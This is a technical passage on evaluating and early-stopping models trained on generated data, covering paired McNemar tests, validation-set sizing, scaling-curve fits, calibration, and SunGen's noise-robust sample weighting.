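With 1,000 items and 85% accuracy, the standard error of the score is 1.1 points. Suppose a later checkpoint scores 83.4%. If the two scores came from separate sets of items, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.6 points. The drop is also 1.6 points, so it could easily be chance.

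Both checkpoints answered the same items, however, and most items are easy for both or hard for both. McNemar's test uses only the items on which they differ. Let $b$ be the number that the earlier checkpoint got right and the later one got wrong, and $c$ the number that went the other way. With 38 items lost and 22 gained,

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{38-22}{\sqrt{60}} \approx 2.1$$

The standard error of the difference is now about 0.8 points, half of what it was. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends an exact version of the test for detecting whether a model has got worse. If the checkpoints were equally good, each of the 60 items would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, and 38 or more losses would occur 2.6% of the time. This is decent but not overwhelming evidence of a decline. Pairing generally saves a lot of data. *Resolution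 Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that, across 40 pairs of language models, the unpaired formula requires a median of 2.15 times as many items.

To plan a validation set, a developer needs a guess at $d$, the share of items on which two checkpoints will differ in correctness. *PolyRoute* (2026) gives an approximate formula for the smallest difference that a paired test can reliably detect. At the usual 5% significance level (two-sided), with an 80% chance of detection, it becomes

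$$\delta \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

| Difference to detect | $d$ = 3% | $d$ = 6% | $d$ = 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 590 items | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| 1 point | 2,400 | 4,700 | 9,400 |
| 0.5 points | 9,400 | 19,000 | 38,000 |

In the example, $d$ is 6%, so a developer would need about 1,800 items to reliably detect a true fall of 1.6 points. With 1,000, they will often miss it. A reported plateau may likewise only mean that the validation set is too small to measure the gain. PolyRoute's test set of 322 items wasn't enough to separate its top five fine-tuned systems, whose scores differed by up to 2.8 points.

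All of these figures assume independent items. For a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller computed a standard error of 0.44 points when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 when allowing for the shared passages. Bayizere's evaluation set had 17,942 rows built from only nine sentences, and Bayizere concluded that the set couldn't support any verdict. Tokens from one document are also far from independent, so when comparing the language-model loss of two checkpoints, the developer can take the difference in loss on each document and compute the standard error over documents.

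Picking the best checkpoint adds another source of error. If twenty checkpoints are equally good and any two of them differ in correctness on about 60 of the 1,000 items, the highest score will be about one point above the average by luck. A test that compares this apparent peak with a later checkpoint will therefore exaggerate the decline. Finding the peak on one set of real items and testing the decline on another is safer.

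A paired test also doesn't show whether a second training run would decline in the same way. Boulila and colleagues trained one of their models three times, changing only the random seed, and its macro-F1 ranged from 0.799 to 0.835. Comparing two datasets or training methods, rather than two checkpoints, requires several runs of each.

### With little or no real data

A small hand-labelled set is still worth having. With 200 items and $d$ at 6%, it can reliably detect only falls of about five points or more, but some declines are much larger. The digit classifier described earlier, which memorised wrong labels, lost 30 points.

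If real inputs are plentiful but labels are scarce, a developer comparing two checkpoints on a task with two possible labels can label only the inputs where the checkpoints disagree. Where they agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so the item doesn't enter McNemar's test. In the example above, the developer could run both checkpoints on 1,000 unlabelled reviews, hand-label only the 60 where they disagree, and get the same $z$. Kübler and colleagues make the general point that removing items on which two models agree doesn't reduce the test's power. The labeller shouldn't know which checkpoint gave which answer. The drawback is that the 60 labels are enough to compare these two checkpoints but not to estimate either one's accuracy.

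Hu, Yuille and Zhou (2023) argue in *Synthetic Data as Validation* for validating on synthetic data instead. They trained networks to outline liver tumours in CT scans, starting from only 25 real training scans. Performance on the test scans rose and then fell during training. With just five real validation scans, the choice of checkpoint was unstable and often poor. They then added artificial tumours of three sizes to 50 healthy scans and validated on the resulting 150 scans. The checkpoints chosen this way were close to the ones that did best on the test data.

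The measured benefit of choosing the checkpoint with synthetic tumours was small. For networks trained on real scans, the score for overlap with the true tumour rose from 26.7% to 27.0% on scans from the same dataset, and from 31.1% to 32.0% on scans from other hospitals. For networks trained on synthetic tumours, the gains were 1.1 and 2.1 points. The 95% intervals extend roughly three to five points either side of each score. Most of the paper's headline improvement, from 26.7% to 34.5%, came from the change in training data. The paper also compared 150 synthetic scans with only five real ones, so it doesn't show that synthetic validation is better than a real set of reasonable size.

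A biased validation set can still identify the best checkpoint if the bias is about the same for every checkpoint. This is plausible when the student trains on real data and the validation set is synthetic, but much less plausible when the same generator produced both the training and validation data. As the student overfits to generated data, the gap between its loss on generated data and its loss on real data grows, so the bias changes from one checkpoint to the next. A generated validation set can still be useful for other purposes, such as learning sample weights despite its noise, but it can't reliably show when the student starts getting worse on real data.

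Validating on data from a different generator helps to some extent. To choose among six generators without a human test set, Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2025), in *RoSE*, trained a small classifier on each generator's data and tested it on data from the other five. Across 33 combinations of task and language, this method picked the best generator 20 times, while always choosing the largest model was right 12 times. On average, classifiers trained on the chosen generator's data scored within 0.76 points of those trained on the best generator's data. The method still needed some real data, because the generators' prompts included ten human examples per label. It also can't detect a pattern that all six generators share, and Cegin and colleagues used it to compare generators, not checkpoints of one student.

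Before relying on a synthetic test set, a developer can check whether it ranks existing models in the same order as real data does, but this is a weak check. In *SynAE*, Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026) masked words in the instructions of a benchmark for tool-using agents and had a language model fill the gaps. As they masked more words, the new tasks differed more from the originals in their tool use, yet the ranking of three agents stayed largely the same. The agents ran on models with about one, four and eight billion parameters, which are far easier to tell apart than neighbouring checkpoints of one student model.

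## Finding where improvement stops and identifying the cause

To find a plateau or turning point, a developer plots results on the real held-out set, once against training time and once against the amount of generated data. These curves show where improvement stops but not why. The same flat line can appear because of the generator, because the student keeps seeing the same samples, or because its learning rate is wrong. The developer can distinguish these causes with more training runs that each change one thing.

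### Over training time

The usual stopping rule has two settings. The minimum gain is the smallest improvement that counts, and the patience is the number of evaluations in a row that may pass without one. The procedure is then:

1. Evaluate the student on the real held-out set at fixed intervals, more than once per epoch if the turning point may come early, and save a checkpoint each time.
2. Stop when the patience runs out, and go back to the best checkpoint.
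3. Repeat the run with several random seeds.

The minimum gain and the patience have to be chosen together. Suppose a student's accuracy rises by 0.2 points at every evaluation. With a minimum gain of 0.5 points and a patience of two, training stops after a total gain of 0.4 points, although the student is still improving. With a patience of three, the total gain reaches 0.6 points and training continues, provided the rule compares each score with the last one that counted as an improvement rather than with the previous evaluation.

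At least one run should continue well past the apparent turning point. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, point out that when the training set contains wrong labels, error on clean data sometimes rises and then falls again. Developers also usually lower the learning rate gradually over a run. A checkpoint from the middle hasn't had the final low-rate phase, so it may be worse than the final checkpoint of a run planned to end at that step. If the best checkpoint is at step 4,000 of 10,000, it is worth training again with a schedule that finishes at 4,000.

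The turning point can come much earlier or later depending on the metric. In *StutterStigma-TR* (2026), which describes classifiers for stigmatising Turkish text about stuttering, validation loss began to rise after the early epochs, but validation F1 did not fall. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports something similar for a one-billion-parameter language model that made 64 passes over 1.5 billion tokens. Its loss rose on both the right and the wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, but the gap between them kept growing, so the model kept getting better at picking the right one. A developer who only needs the student's top answer should therefore stop on accuracy or F1, though loss is the better guide if the student's probabilities matter.

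Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much choosing a checkpoint helps. In 75 fine-tuning runs of language models, mostly on mathematics, the best and worst checkpoints of a run typically differed by 3.5 points of test accuracy. But the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was on average 0.76 points worse than the last one. Most of the validation problems came from the same source as the training data, MetaMathQA, in which a language model had rewritten human-written problems. Selecting by validation loss was therefore close to stopping on a generated held-out set, and it stopped too early.

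In the 60 mathematics runs with complete records, choosing a checkpoint by accuracy on about 310 validation problems gave results 0.71 points better than choosing by loss. But it beat using the last checkpoint by only 0.01 points, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to 0.35. These runs were short, at most 756 steps, and may not have had a substantial turning point. Even so, the results show that a developer should compare the chosen checkpoint with the last one before crediting early stopping with a gain.

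The best of many scores is partly luck. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) compared the model with the best test score to the one a validation set would have picked, across 58 classification datasets. The difference in test accuracy was 0.11 points with two candidates and 0.27 with eighty. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found that reporting the best of ten random seeds added 0.016 to the AUC (the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one), and reporting the best of a hundred added 0.026. This gain shrinks with the square root of the size of the evaluation set and had practically vanished at 5,000 examples.

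These biases are small, but so are many of the declines a developer is looking for. If there are too few real items for the separate sets recommended earlier, the developer can use cross-fitting, one of the corrections *BRIDGE* (2026) lists. The developer splits the items in half, chooses the checkpoint on one half and scores it on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the scores. Chang and colleagues also use random halves to measure how much choosing a checkpoint inflates its score. They score the chosen checkpoint on both halves and average the difference over 200 splits.

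Running several seeds also gives a rough test of whether the decline is real. If it weren't, each seed would be about equally likely to get better or worse between the chosen step and the end, so five seeds would all get worse about 3% of the time. This calculation holds only if the developer chose the step using other runs or other items.

### Over data quantity

To test the effect of dataset size, the developer trains a new student at each of several sizes, doubling the size each time. It helps if each set contains the previous one, because the comparison then depends less on which samples were drawn. Each size also needs its own learning rate and number of steps, chosen on real validation data. Fixed settings may suit small sets but undertrain the student on large ones, which would look like a plateau.

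Retuning matters more than one might expect. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tried to fit a curve to the best loss at each size. With four combinations of training settings per size, which is about what many developers would try, they saw no regular curve. With 64 the curve was visible but imprecise, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. They varied model size and data size together, so the exact numbers don't carry over to a series of generated datasets. Larger models were also easier to tune.

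The false plateau described earlier, in the film-review results of Gao and colleagues, also appears on Amazon reviews. These are the accuracies of their small student on three sets of real reviews, without the sample weights that their own method adds:

| Generated examples | IMDb | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 62.40% | 74.46% | 75.22% |
| 20,000 | 65.12% | 75.78% | 79.55% |
| 50,000 | 68.12% | 78.14% | 80.81% |
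| 100,000 | 71.28% | 80.25% | 82.97% |
| 200,000 | 71.52% | 80.48% | 84.95% |
| 1,000,000 | 78.29% | 82.47% | 86.28% |

On Amazon, going from 100,000 to 200,000 examples added only 0.23 points, but going from 200,000 to 1 million added 1.99. The Yelp results have no similar plateau.

Ordinary noise could explain the plateau on IMDb. Across the series, accuracy rose by an average of 2.4 points per doubling. Compared with a steady rise at that rate, the result at 100,000 is 0.9 points too high and the result at 200,000 is 1.2 points too low. Single training runs could plausibly vary by that much, and a high result followed by a low one can make a steady rise look flat. A reasonable rule is to call a flat stretch a plateau only if it lasts for at least two doublings and the developer has trained with several seeds at each size.

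### Extrapolating the curve

When more doublings are too expensive, developers often fit a curve and extrapolate. The usual form is

$$L(n) = E + B\,n^{-b}$$

where $n$ is the amount of generated data and $E$ is the floor that the loss approaches. With losses at 1, 2 and 4 units of data, the fit needs only arithmetic, because each doubling multiplies the distance to the floor by the same ratio $r = 2^{-b}$. Suppose the losses are 3.20, 3.05 and 2.95. The first doubling gained 0.15 and the second gained 0.10, so $r = 0.10/0.15 = 2/3$ and $b \approx 0.58$. If the gains keep shrinking by this ratio, all future doublings together will gain

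$$0.10 \times \frac{r}{1-r} = 0.20$$

so the floor is $2.95 - 0.20 = 2.75$.

Now change the last loss slightly:

| Last loss | Floor $E$ | Predicted loss at 8 units | Data needed to reach 2.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.94 | 2.638 | 2.859 | 9 units |
| 2.95 | 2.750 | 2.883 | 13 units |
| 2.96 | 2.825 | 2.906 | 39 units |

An increase of 0.01 in one measurement raises the floor by 0.075 and triples the data needed to reach a loss of 2.85. A small error in the last loss moves the floor by $1/(1-r)^2$ times as much, which is a factor of nine here. If all three losses have independent standard errors of 0.005, the standard error of the floor is about 0.08. The prediction for the next doubling is much less sensitive to these errors.

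Leaving the floor out of the fit is worse. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that this can easily cut the exponent $b$ by more than half. In the example, $b$ would fall from 0.58 to about 0.06, and the fitted curve would have no plateau.

More measurements help less than one would hope. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for different curves of this kind that fit the same data almost equally well. On one artificial dataset, two curves with fitting errors within 1% of the best possible gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 74.6. On four published series of training runs, the estimates differed by factors of 14 to 146 among curves that fit at least as well as the one produced by the standard procedure. These are extrapolations to about 300 times the largest run, much further than most developers of a fine-tuning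 set need to go. However, Lourie and colleagues also found that estimates of the floor varied greatly between independent samples of 128 runs, and concluded that they aren't reliable until the curve has started to level off.

The IMDb series has the same problem over a much shorter range. An exact fit to the error rates at 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 examples gives a ceiling of 71.5% accuracy, but the student reached 78.3% with a million. Fitting all five sizes up to 200,000 is better but barely narrows down the ceiling, since curves with ceilings of 76%, 79% and 100% all miss the five points by about half a percentage point on average. These curves predict between 73.7% and 76.4% at a million examples, still below the actual result.

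Some precautions make a fit less misleading:

- Fit the curve without the largest size and check whether it predicts that size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends this kind of test, and notes that an error in the floor also distorts the exponent.
- Look for a pattern in the errors of the fit. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) treats a trend in them as a sign that the slope or the floor is changing.
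- Restrict the floor to possible values and flag any fit that ends at a limit. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) did this with seven data sizes, and also flagged fits in which $B$ had shrunk to zero.

A carefully measured curve is probably good enough to decide whether doubling the data again is worthwhile. Guo and colleagues' accurate predictions also went only one doubling beyond their data. The fitted floor, $E$, is much weaker evidence. It can't be used to predict whether a plateau is temporary and will end when the student has seen enough real samples. It also doesn't identify a cause, because it combines the unpredictability of real text, the generator's mismatch and the limits of the student.

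### Separating the causes

Each of these controls changes one thing and compares the outcome on the real held-out set, using the paired test described earlier:

| Control | Keep the same | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh generated samples in place of repeated ones | Student, number of steps | A later or smaller decline points to memorising. An unchanged curve points elsewhere. |
| Hand check of 200 labels | Nothing to train | Many wrong labels make them a likely cause. Few make habits or missing content likelier. |
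| Another generator or prompt | Number of examples, steps | A different plateau means the old generator or prompt was limiting. The same plateau means a shared fault or a limit of the student. |
| Real examples in place of a tenth of the generated ones | Total size, steps | A clear gain points to the distribution gap. No gain makes it a less likely cause. |
| Another student size or learning rate | Data | A higher plateau means the student or its training was limiting. |

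Developers should run the last control early, because it needs no new data and some plateaus have nothing to do with generated text. A developer with enough real data can also train the same student on that data alone. If the student stalls at the same level, the generator is probably not the problem. If a larger student's performance peaks earlier and then falls further, that suggests memorisation rather than a lack of capacity.

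For the hand check, suppose 30 of 200 randomly chosen labels are wrong. The estimated error rate is 15%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{200}} \approx 2.5\%$$

so the true rate is probably between 10% and 20%. That is precise enough to tell a serious labelling problem from a minor one, but not to compare two generators with error rates of 12% and 15%. If all 200 labels are right, the true rate is probably below 1.5%. It is worth mixing in some human-labelled examples without telling the checker which is which, because people also disagree with human labels. The checker should write down what the wrong examples have in common, since 30 errors that mostly involve sarcasm call for a different remedy from 30 unrelated ones.

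Training on data from another generator tests for two possible causes of the plateau together, the first generator's recurring patterns and the content missing from its output. The comparison needs equal numbers of examples, or of tokens if one generator's text is much longer. If changing only the prompt raises the plateau, the first generator could already produce better data but the old prompt didn't elicit it.

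Replacing some generated examples with real ones can have a large effect. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) took eight fact-checking and question-answering datasets and replaced more and more of the human examples with generated ones, keeping the training set the same size. On almost all the datasets, performance dropped only slightly until 90% of the examples were generated, then considerably when they replaced the rest. In most of the datasets they used to study this final 10%, 125 human examples out of 5,000 were enough for a reliable gain. So if replacing a tenth of the generated examples with real ones makes no difference, the distribution gap is probably not what limits the student, at least on tasks like these.

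Part of the gain could come from quirks that the human training and test examples share, such as wording that reveals the label. Ashok and May examined this for fact checking by training on some datasets and testing on another. More generated data still made results worse, so shared quirks can't be the whole explanation.

A model's peak accuracy and its later decline can have different causes. For example, a classifier might peak at 85% validation accuracy and fall to 82% with more epochs. Suppose it stays at 85% when trained on fresh synthetic samples instead of repeated ones, and peaks at 88% when real examples replace a tenth of the data. Memorisation then explains the decline, but the gap between the synthetic and real distributions limited the peak to 85%. A developer who tested only fresh samples would prevent the decline but might conclude that the data were fine.

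### Early signs

Some measurements may change before accuracy on real data does, most obviously the gap between the student's loss on real held-out data and its loss on generated held-out data. If the student is still improving on generated data when its real loss reaches its minimum, the gap must already be growing just before that minimum. But the gap can also widen while the student is improving on both. If the generated loss falls by 0.10 in an epoch and the real loss falls by 0.02, the gap widens by 0.08. A widening gap is therefore a good reason to evaluate more often, but isn't enough to justify stopping.

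Rising perplexity on human text is more serious in pretraining, where the goal is to predict such text. In fine-tuning it is ambiguous, because a student that learns to answer in a fixed format may become worse at predicting ordinary prose without getting worse at its task.

Calibration is a third candidate. A student is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $N$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

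$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, and the other two terms are their accuracy and average confidence. Suppose 600 predictions have an average confidence of 95% and are right 85% of the time, and another 400 have an average confidence of 70% and are right 68% of the time. The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.02 = 0.068$. Even a perfectly calibrated student would have an ECE of about 0.03 by chance, given 1,000 predictions spread evenly over ten bins.

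There is a plausible reason for calibration to worsen first. A student that memorises its training set learns to give very confident answers, and its confidence on new examples can rise before any of its top answers change. Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, report exactly this order. They fine-tuned Pythia models on five tasks, had the fine-tuned models generate new examples without any filtering, and trained on mixtures with up to 50% generated data. With 30% generated data on school mathematics problems, the 6.9-billion-parameter model's results were:

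| Round | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before generated data | 24.1% | 0.08 |
| 1 | 23.8% | 0.14 |
| 2 | 21.3% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 18.9% | 0.28 |

ECE rises sharply in the first round, while accuracy doesn't clearly fall until the second. This pattern relies on a first-round accuracy of 23.8%, but the paper's main results table gives 19.3% for the same model, task, mixture and round, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. If 19.3% is right, accuracy had already fallen by a fifth when ECE rose, so the rise in ECE was not an early warning.

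Even with the more favourable number, the results don't show whether ECE rises first within a single run, which is what a developer needs to know, because each round is a new cycle of generating and training. The starting model had also trained for fewer epochs than the model in round 1, so some of the rise in ECE could come from extra passes over the same human examples. The table has no ECE for a model trained for those extra passes without generated data.

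Other figures in the paper are also inconsistent. The paper reports about 180 runs, but five tasks, six mixtures and three seeds make 90. It gives 27% as the safe share of generated data for the largest model, while its own formula gives about 16%. Du and colleagues also say that a 50% rise in ECE predicted a later fall in accuracy with 91% precision, but that figure deserves little weight given these problems.

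There is little other evidence. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) followed Pythia models through pretraining and found that on next-word prediction, ECE settled at a low level early on while accuracy kept improving. ECE rose at the last checkpoint in one test, which the paper mentions only as a possible sign of overfitting. Calibration is worth recording because it takes almost no extra work if the developer already evaluates on labelled real data. For now, though, a rise in ECE justifies little more than a closer look at accuracy.

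### Stopping without clean validation data

Developers who have no real labelled data can still detect some memorising. The simplest method is to stop when accuracy falls on held-out data with the same kind of label errors as the training set. For two labels and errors that strike at random with probability $\eta$, Toner and Storkey's formula for the measured error rate becomes

$$R_{\text{noisy}} = (1-2\eta)\,R_{\text{clean}} + \eta$$

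If a fifth of the validation labels are wrong, a student with a true error rate of 10% has a measured error rate of 26%. The measured rate still rises and falls with the true one, so the same checkpoint scores best given enough data. But differences between checkpoints shrink to 60% of their true size, so detecting them takes about three times as many examples, or more.

Toner and Storkey proved that this guarantee holds only for errors that are equally likely everywhere and between every pair of labels. In their experiments, the method worked more widely. They added label errors to image datasets and stopped training after ten epochs without improvement. In 93% of 60 combinations of dataset and loss function, the result was as good as stopping on clean labels, or within the margin of error. On one of the ten datasets, however, training to the end gave better results than stopping on either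 clean or noisy labels, with all six loss functions.

The method requires that the correct label be the most common one for every kind of input, and that every input fit one of the available labels. Generated reviews can break both conditions. If the generator mislabels most sarcastic reviews, a student that learns the mistake gains accuracy on the noisy set. An off-task text, such as one about a car park, has no correct label.

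Label Wave, a method from Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, needs no held-out set. After each epoch it counts the training examples for which the student's predicted label has changed:

$$\mathrm{PC}_t = \sum_i \mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat{y}_i^{\,t} \neq \hat{y}_i^{\,t-1}\bigr]$$

It averages this count over the last few epochs and stops training at the first minimum. The student's predictions become more stable while it learns patterns that many examples share. When it starts to fit individual wrong labels, this also changes its predictions for other examples, and the count rises.

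With 40% of the labels wrong in a standard image dataset, Label Wave picked a checkpoint with 81.6% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for the best checkpoint in hindsight. Holding out a fifth of the noisy data for validation gave 78.9%, partly because it left less data for training. In Yuan and colleagues' main tests, the method came within one percentage point of the best checkpoint. Almost all of these tests used images. On the one text dataset, of news articles, a small network that was not a pretrained language model reached 42.1%, against a best of 42.6%. Yuan and colleagues say the method doesn't work with very few wrong labels or with strong regularisation, because the count of changes may have no minimum. Fine-tuning for two or three epochs also gives too few points to find one, so a developer would have to count changes every few hundred steps.

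Both methods look for memorised errors, so they may miss systematic errors that the student learns from the generator. The 200 hand-checked labels can help if half come from the training set and half from generated examples kept out of it. At each checkpoint, the developer counts how often the student repeats the generator's wrong label. If the student does this increasingly often on the training examples but rarely on the held-out ones, it is memorising, and stopping earlier should help. If repetition is common on both, the student has learned the mistake as a rule, and the labels need correcting.

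## Limiting the damage from wrong labels and off-task text

The clearest documented case of a student overfitting to wrong labels is the 2022 film-review experiment mentioned earlier. Gao and colleagues trained a small LSTM (a network that reads a text one word at a time, here with about seven million parameters and no pretraining) on reviews from GPT2-XL. Its accuracy kept rising on the generated training set but fell on real reviews. When they trained the same network on reviews selected by their method, SunGen, its accuracy on real reviews kept improving with more epochs. This is good evidence that the reviews SunGen left out caused the decline.

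GPT2-XL is a 2019 model, and current generators make far fewer mistakes of this kind. For tasks where generators still often get the label wrong, a developer can give suspect samples less weight, make it harder for the student to fit them, or remove them before training.

### How a prompt with one label produces text with another

Wrong labels arise in ZEROGEN because the generator picks one token at a time. A prompt that asks for a negative review makes negative wording more likely, but positive wording remains possible. If a positive phrase appears, the rest of the review tends to be positive too. If each token of a 40-token review had a 0.5% chance of reversing the sentiment, only $0.995^{40}$, or about 82%, of the reviews would keep the intended sentiment.

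Sometimes the last word of a text decides its label. *Tuning Language Models as Training Data Generators for Augmentation-Enhanced Few-Shot Learning* (Meng, Michalski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "a movie where the ending feels like a cop-out", which becomes praise if "revelation" replaces "cop-out".

More varied sampling makes such turns more common because it picks less likely tokens more often. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, top-$k$ sampling draws from the $k$ most likely, and nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, here 0.9. Ye and colleagues compared the three methods on generated film reviews. They checked the labels with a classifier trained on human-labelled reviews and measured overlap in wording with Self-BLEU, which is lower when the reviews differ more.

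| Sampling | Overlap | Labels that pass the check | Accuracy of DistilBERT student | Accuracy of LSTM student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.92 | 99.7% | 74.4% | 54.7% |
| Top 5 | 0.59 | 94.5% | 79.5% | 57.3% |
| Top 40 | 0.25 | 84.9% | 83.7% | 72.2% |
| Top 80 | 0.20 | 84.1% | 83.7% | 71.1% |
| Nucleus | 0.15 | 82.5% | 83.4% | 71.8% |

Greedy decoding gave the cleanest labels but the worst students, because the reviews it produces are nearly all alike. On this task it was better to accept some wrong labels and limit their damage later. The balance differs on QNLI, where the student must decide whether a sentence answers a question. The share of QNLI labels that passed the check fell from 83% with greedy decoding to 63% with nucleus sampling, and DistilBERT did best with top-5 sampling.

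Tasks with pairs of sentences are harder because the second sentence must have an exact relation to the first. In *Generating Training Data with Language Models*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2022) gave their generator a sentence followed by "In other words," to get a second sentence implied by the first. After a sentence that listed a play's cast, the generator wrote that many of its members weren't in the original Broadway cast, which the first sentence doesn't imply.

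The 2023 paper measured how often this happens with a generator that had already trained on 16 real examples per label. With standard training, about 92% of its film-review sentences but only 57% of its QNLI pairs had the right label. QNLI has two labels, so random labels would be right half the time. Training the generator with more weight on the words that distinguish one label from another raised the QNLI figure to 60%.

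A larger generator doesn't always help. When Ye and colleagues replaced GPT2-XL with the 175-billion-parameter OPT, DistilBERT's accuracy on real film reviews fell from 84.3% to 80.0%. They used the same prompt for both models and suggest that it didn't suit OPT.

### Learning a weight for each sample

SunGen gives each generated sample a weight between 0 and 1. Earlier methods also learned such weights, but they needed a validation set with clean labels. SunGen uses generated samples for validation too, and works as follows:

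1. Give every training sample a weight $w_i$ of 0.5.
2. Train the student for one epoch on the weighted cross-entropy, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i\,\ell_{\text{CE}}(x_i, y_i)$.
3. Measure the student on generated validation samples with a different loss that tolerates wrong labels.
4. Change each weight in the direction that would have lowered the validation loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 fifty times.

The developer can then train on all samples with the final weights, or draw a subset in which high-weight samples are more likely to appear and train on it normally.

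Step 4 needs to know how a sample's weight affected the validation loss. SunGen approximates this by looking only at the last training step. If $g_i$ is the gradient of sample $i$'s loss, $g_{\text{val}}$ is the gradient of the validation loss, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, then

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{val}}}{\partial w_i} \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\; g_{\text{val}} \cdot g_i$$

When the gradients for the sample and the validation set point in similar directions, fitting the sample also helps on the validation set, so its weight goes up. A glowing review labeled negative usually produces a gradient that points the other way, so its weight goes down. This works only if most validation labels are right and the wrong ones don't dominate the loss.

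Cross-entropy fails the second condition. If the student gives a wrong validation label a probability of 0.01, which is sensible, the loss is 4.6. At 0.0001 it is 9.2. A few wrong labels can therefore outweigh many correct ones. Gao and colleagues use reversed cross-entropy instead, which simplifies to

$$\ell(x, y) = a\,\bigl(1 - p_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr)$$

with $a$ a positive constant. No single label can add more than $a$, however confident the student is.

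Switching the validation loss in step 3 from ordinary to reversed cross-entropy raised the LSTM's score on IMDb from 74.1% to 84.1%. Mean absolute error did equally well, but this isn't independent support for the reversed loss, because both are proportional to $1 - p_\theta(y \mid x)$.

Training the student directly on the robust loss would be simpler, but it makes optimisation harder. Cross-entropy gives the largest gradients for labels to which the student assigns low probability. For a label with a probability of 0.01, the robust loss gives a gradient of only about $0.01a$ with respect to the label's logit, so a student that starts out badly wrong learns very slowly. In a test with a million generated samples per task, direct training on the robust loss reached 81.9% on IMDb, against 78.3% for cross-entropy and 86.6% for SunGen. On Amazon and Yelp, it scored about one point lower than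 cross-entropy.

### Why noisy validation labels can be good enough

As described earlier, random label errors shrink the differences in measured error rate between checkpoints but don't change which one scores best. The same holds for any loss whose values over the $K$ possible labels add up to a constant, whatever the student predicts:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell(x, j) = C$$

The robust loss above satisfies this with $C = a(K-1)$, because the probabilities add up to 1. Now suppose that each correct label $y$ has a probability $r$ of turning into a wrong one, with all $K-1$ wrong labels equally likely. The expected loss on the noisy label $\tilde y$ is

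$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(x,\tilde y) = (1-r)\,\ell(x,y) + \frac{r}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq y}\ell(x,j)$$

The sum on the right equals $C - \ell(x,y)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(x,\tilde y) = \left(1 - \frac{rK}{K-1}\right)\ell(x,y) + \frac{rC}{K-1}$$

The last term is the same for every student, so label noise only rescales the loss. The student that does best on noisy labels also does best on clean ones, as long as $r$ is below $(K-1)/K$.

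For the generated film reviews, Gao and colleagues' checking classifier disagreed with about 24% of the labels. With two labels, the factor is $1 - 0.24 \times 2 = 0.52$, so detecting a difference between students takes roughly four times as many validation samples. This is acceptable when a generator can write more. The factor is uncertain because the same classifier also disagreed with 4% of human labels, and Ye and colleagues' estimate of 17.5% wrong labels would make the factor 0.65.

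The derivation assumes that errors are equally likely for every review. Gao and colleagues also give proofs under two weaker conditions, both of which require a student that can reach zero loss on clean data. The first allows error rates to differ between labels, as long as each true label is kept more often than it is changed to any particular wrong one. The second allows the error rate to differ between texts, as long as it is below $(K-1)/K$ for every text.

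The sarcastic and off-task reviews discussed earlier can violate even these conditions. If the generator mislabels 80% of sarcastic reviews, the factor for them is $1 - 0.8 \times 2 = -0.6$, and SunGen would tend to raise the weights of the mislabelled sarcastic reviews and lower those of the correctly labelled ones. For off-task text that appears equally often under both labels, the factor is zero, so the validation loss cannot be used to decide how to weight it. In practice, however, SunGen gave some off-task reviews low weights.

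Their main theorem also assumes that some set of weights turns the generated distribution into the real one. No weights can do that if the generator never produces some kinds of real reviews. The weights also don't correct generator habits, because a shortcut such as looking for "Unfortunately" lowers the loss on the generated validation set too.

### What the weights achieved

The table gives accuracy on real test data. The averages cover eight tasks, from classifying film reviews to sorting encyclopedia articles by topic. GPT2-XL generated all the synthetic data.

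| Student | Training data | IMDb | Amazon | Yelp | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Generated, unweighted | 71.52% | 80.48% | 84.95% | 74.35% |
| LSTM | Generated, SunGen | 84.10% | 84.22% | 89.06% | 81.61% |
| LSTM | Human-labelled | 84.60% | 86.36% | 91.30% | 86.89% |
| DistilBERT | Generated, unweighted | 84.28% | 87.19% | 87.58% | 83.20% |
| DistilBERT | Generated, SunGen | 89.38% | 89.01% | 89.19% | 86.00% |
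| DistilBERT | Human-labelled | 87.24% | 92.63% | 95.42% | 92.28% |

SunGen helped on every task, but it helped the LSTM much more than DistilBERT. Gao and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes a student more robust to wrong labels. If so, developers who fine-tune a pretrained model should expect gains closer to three points than seven.

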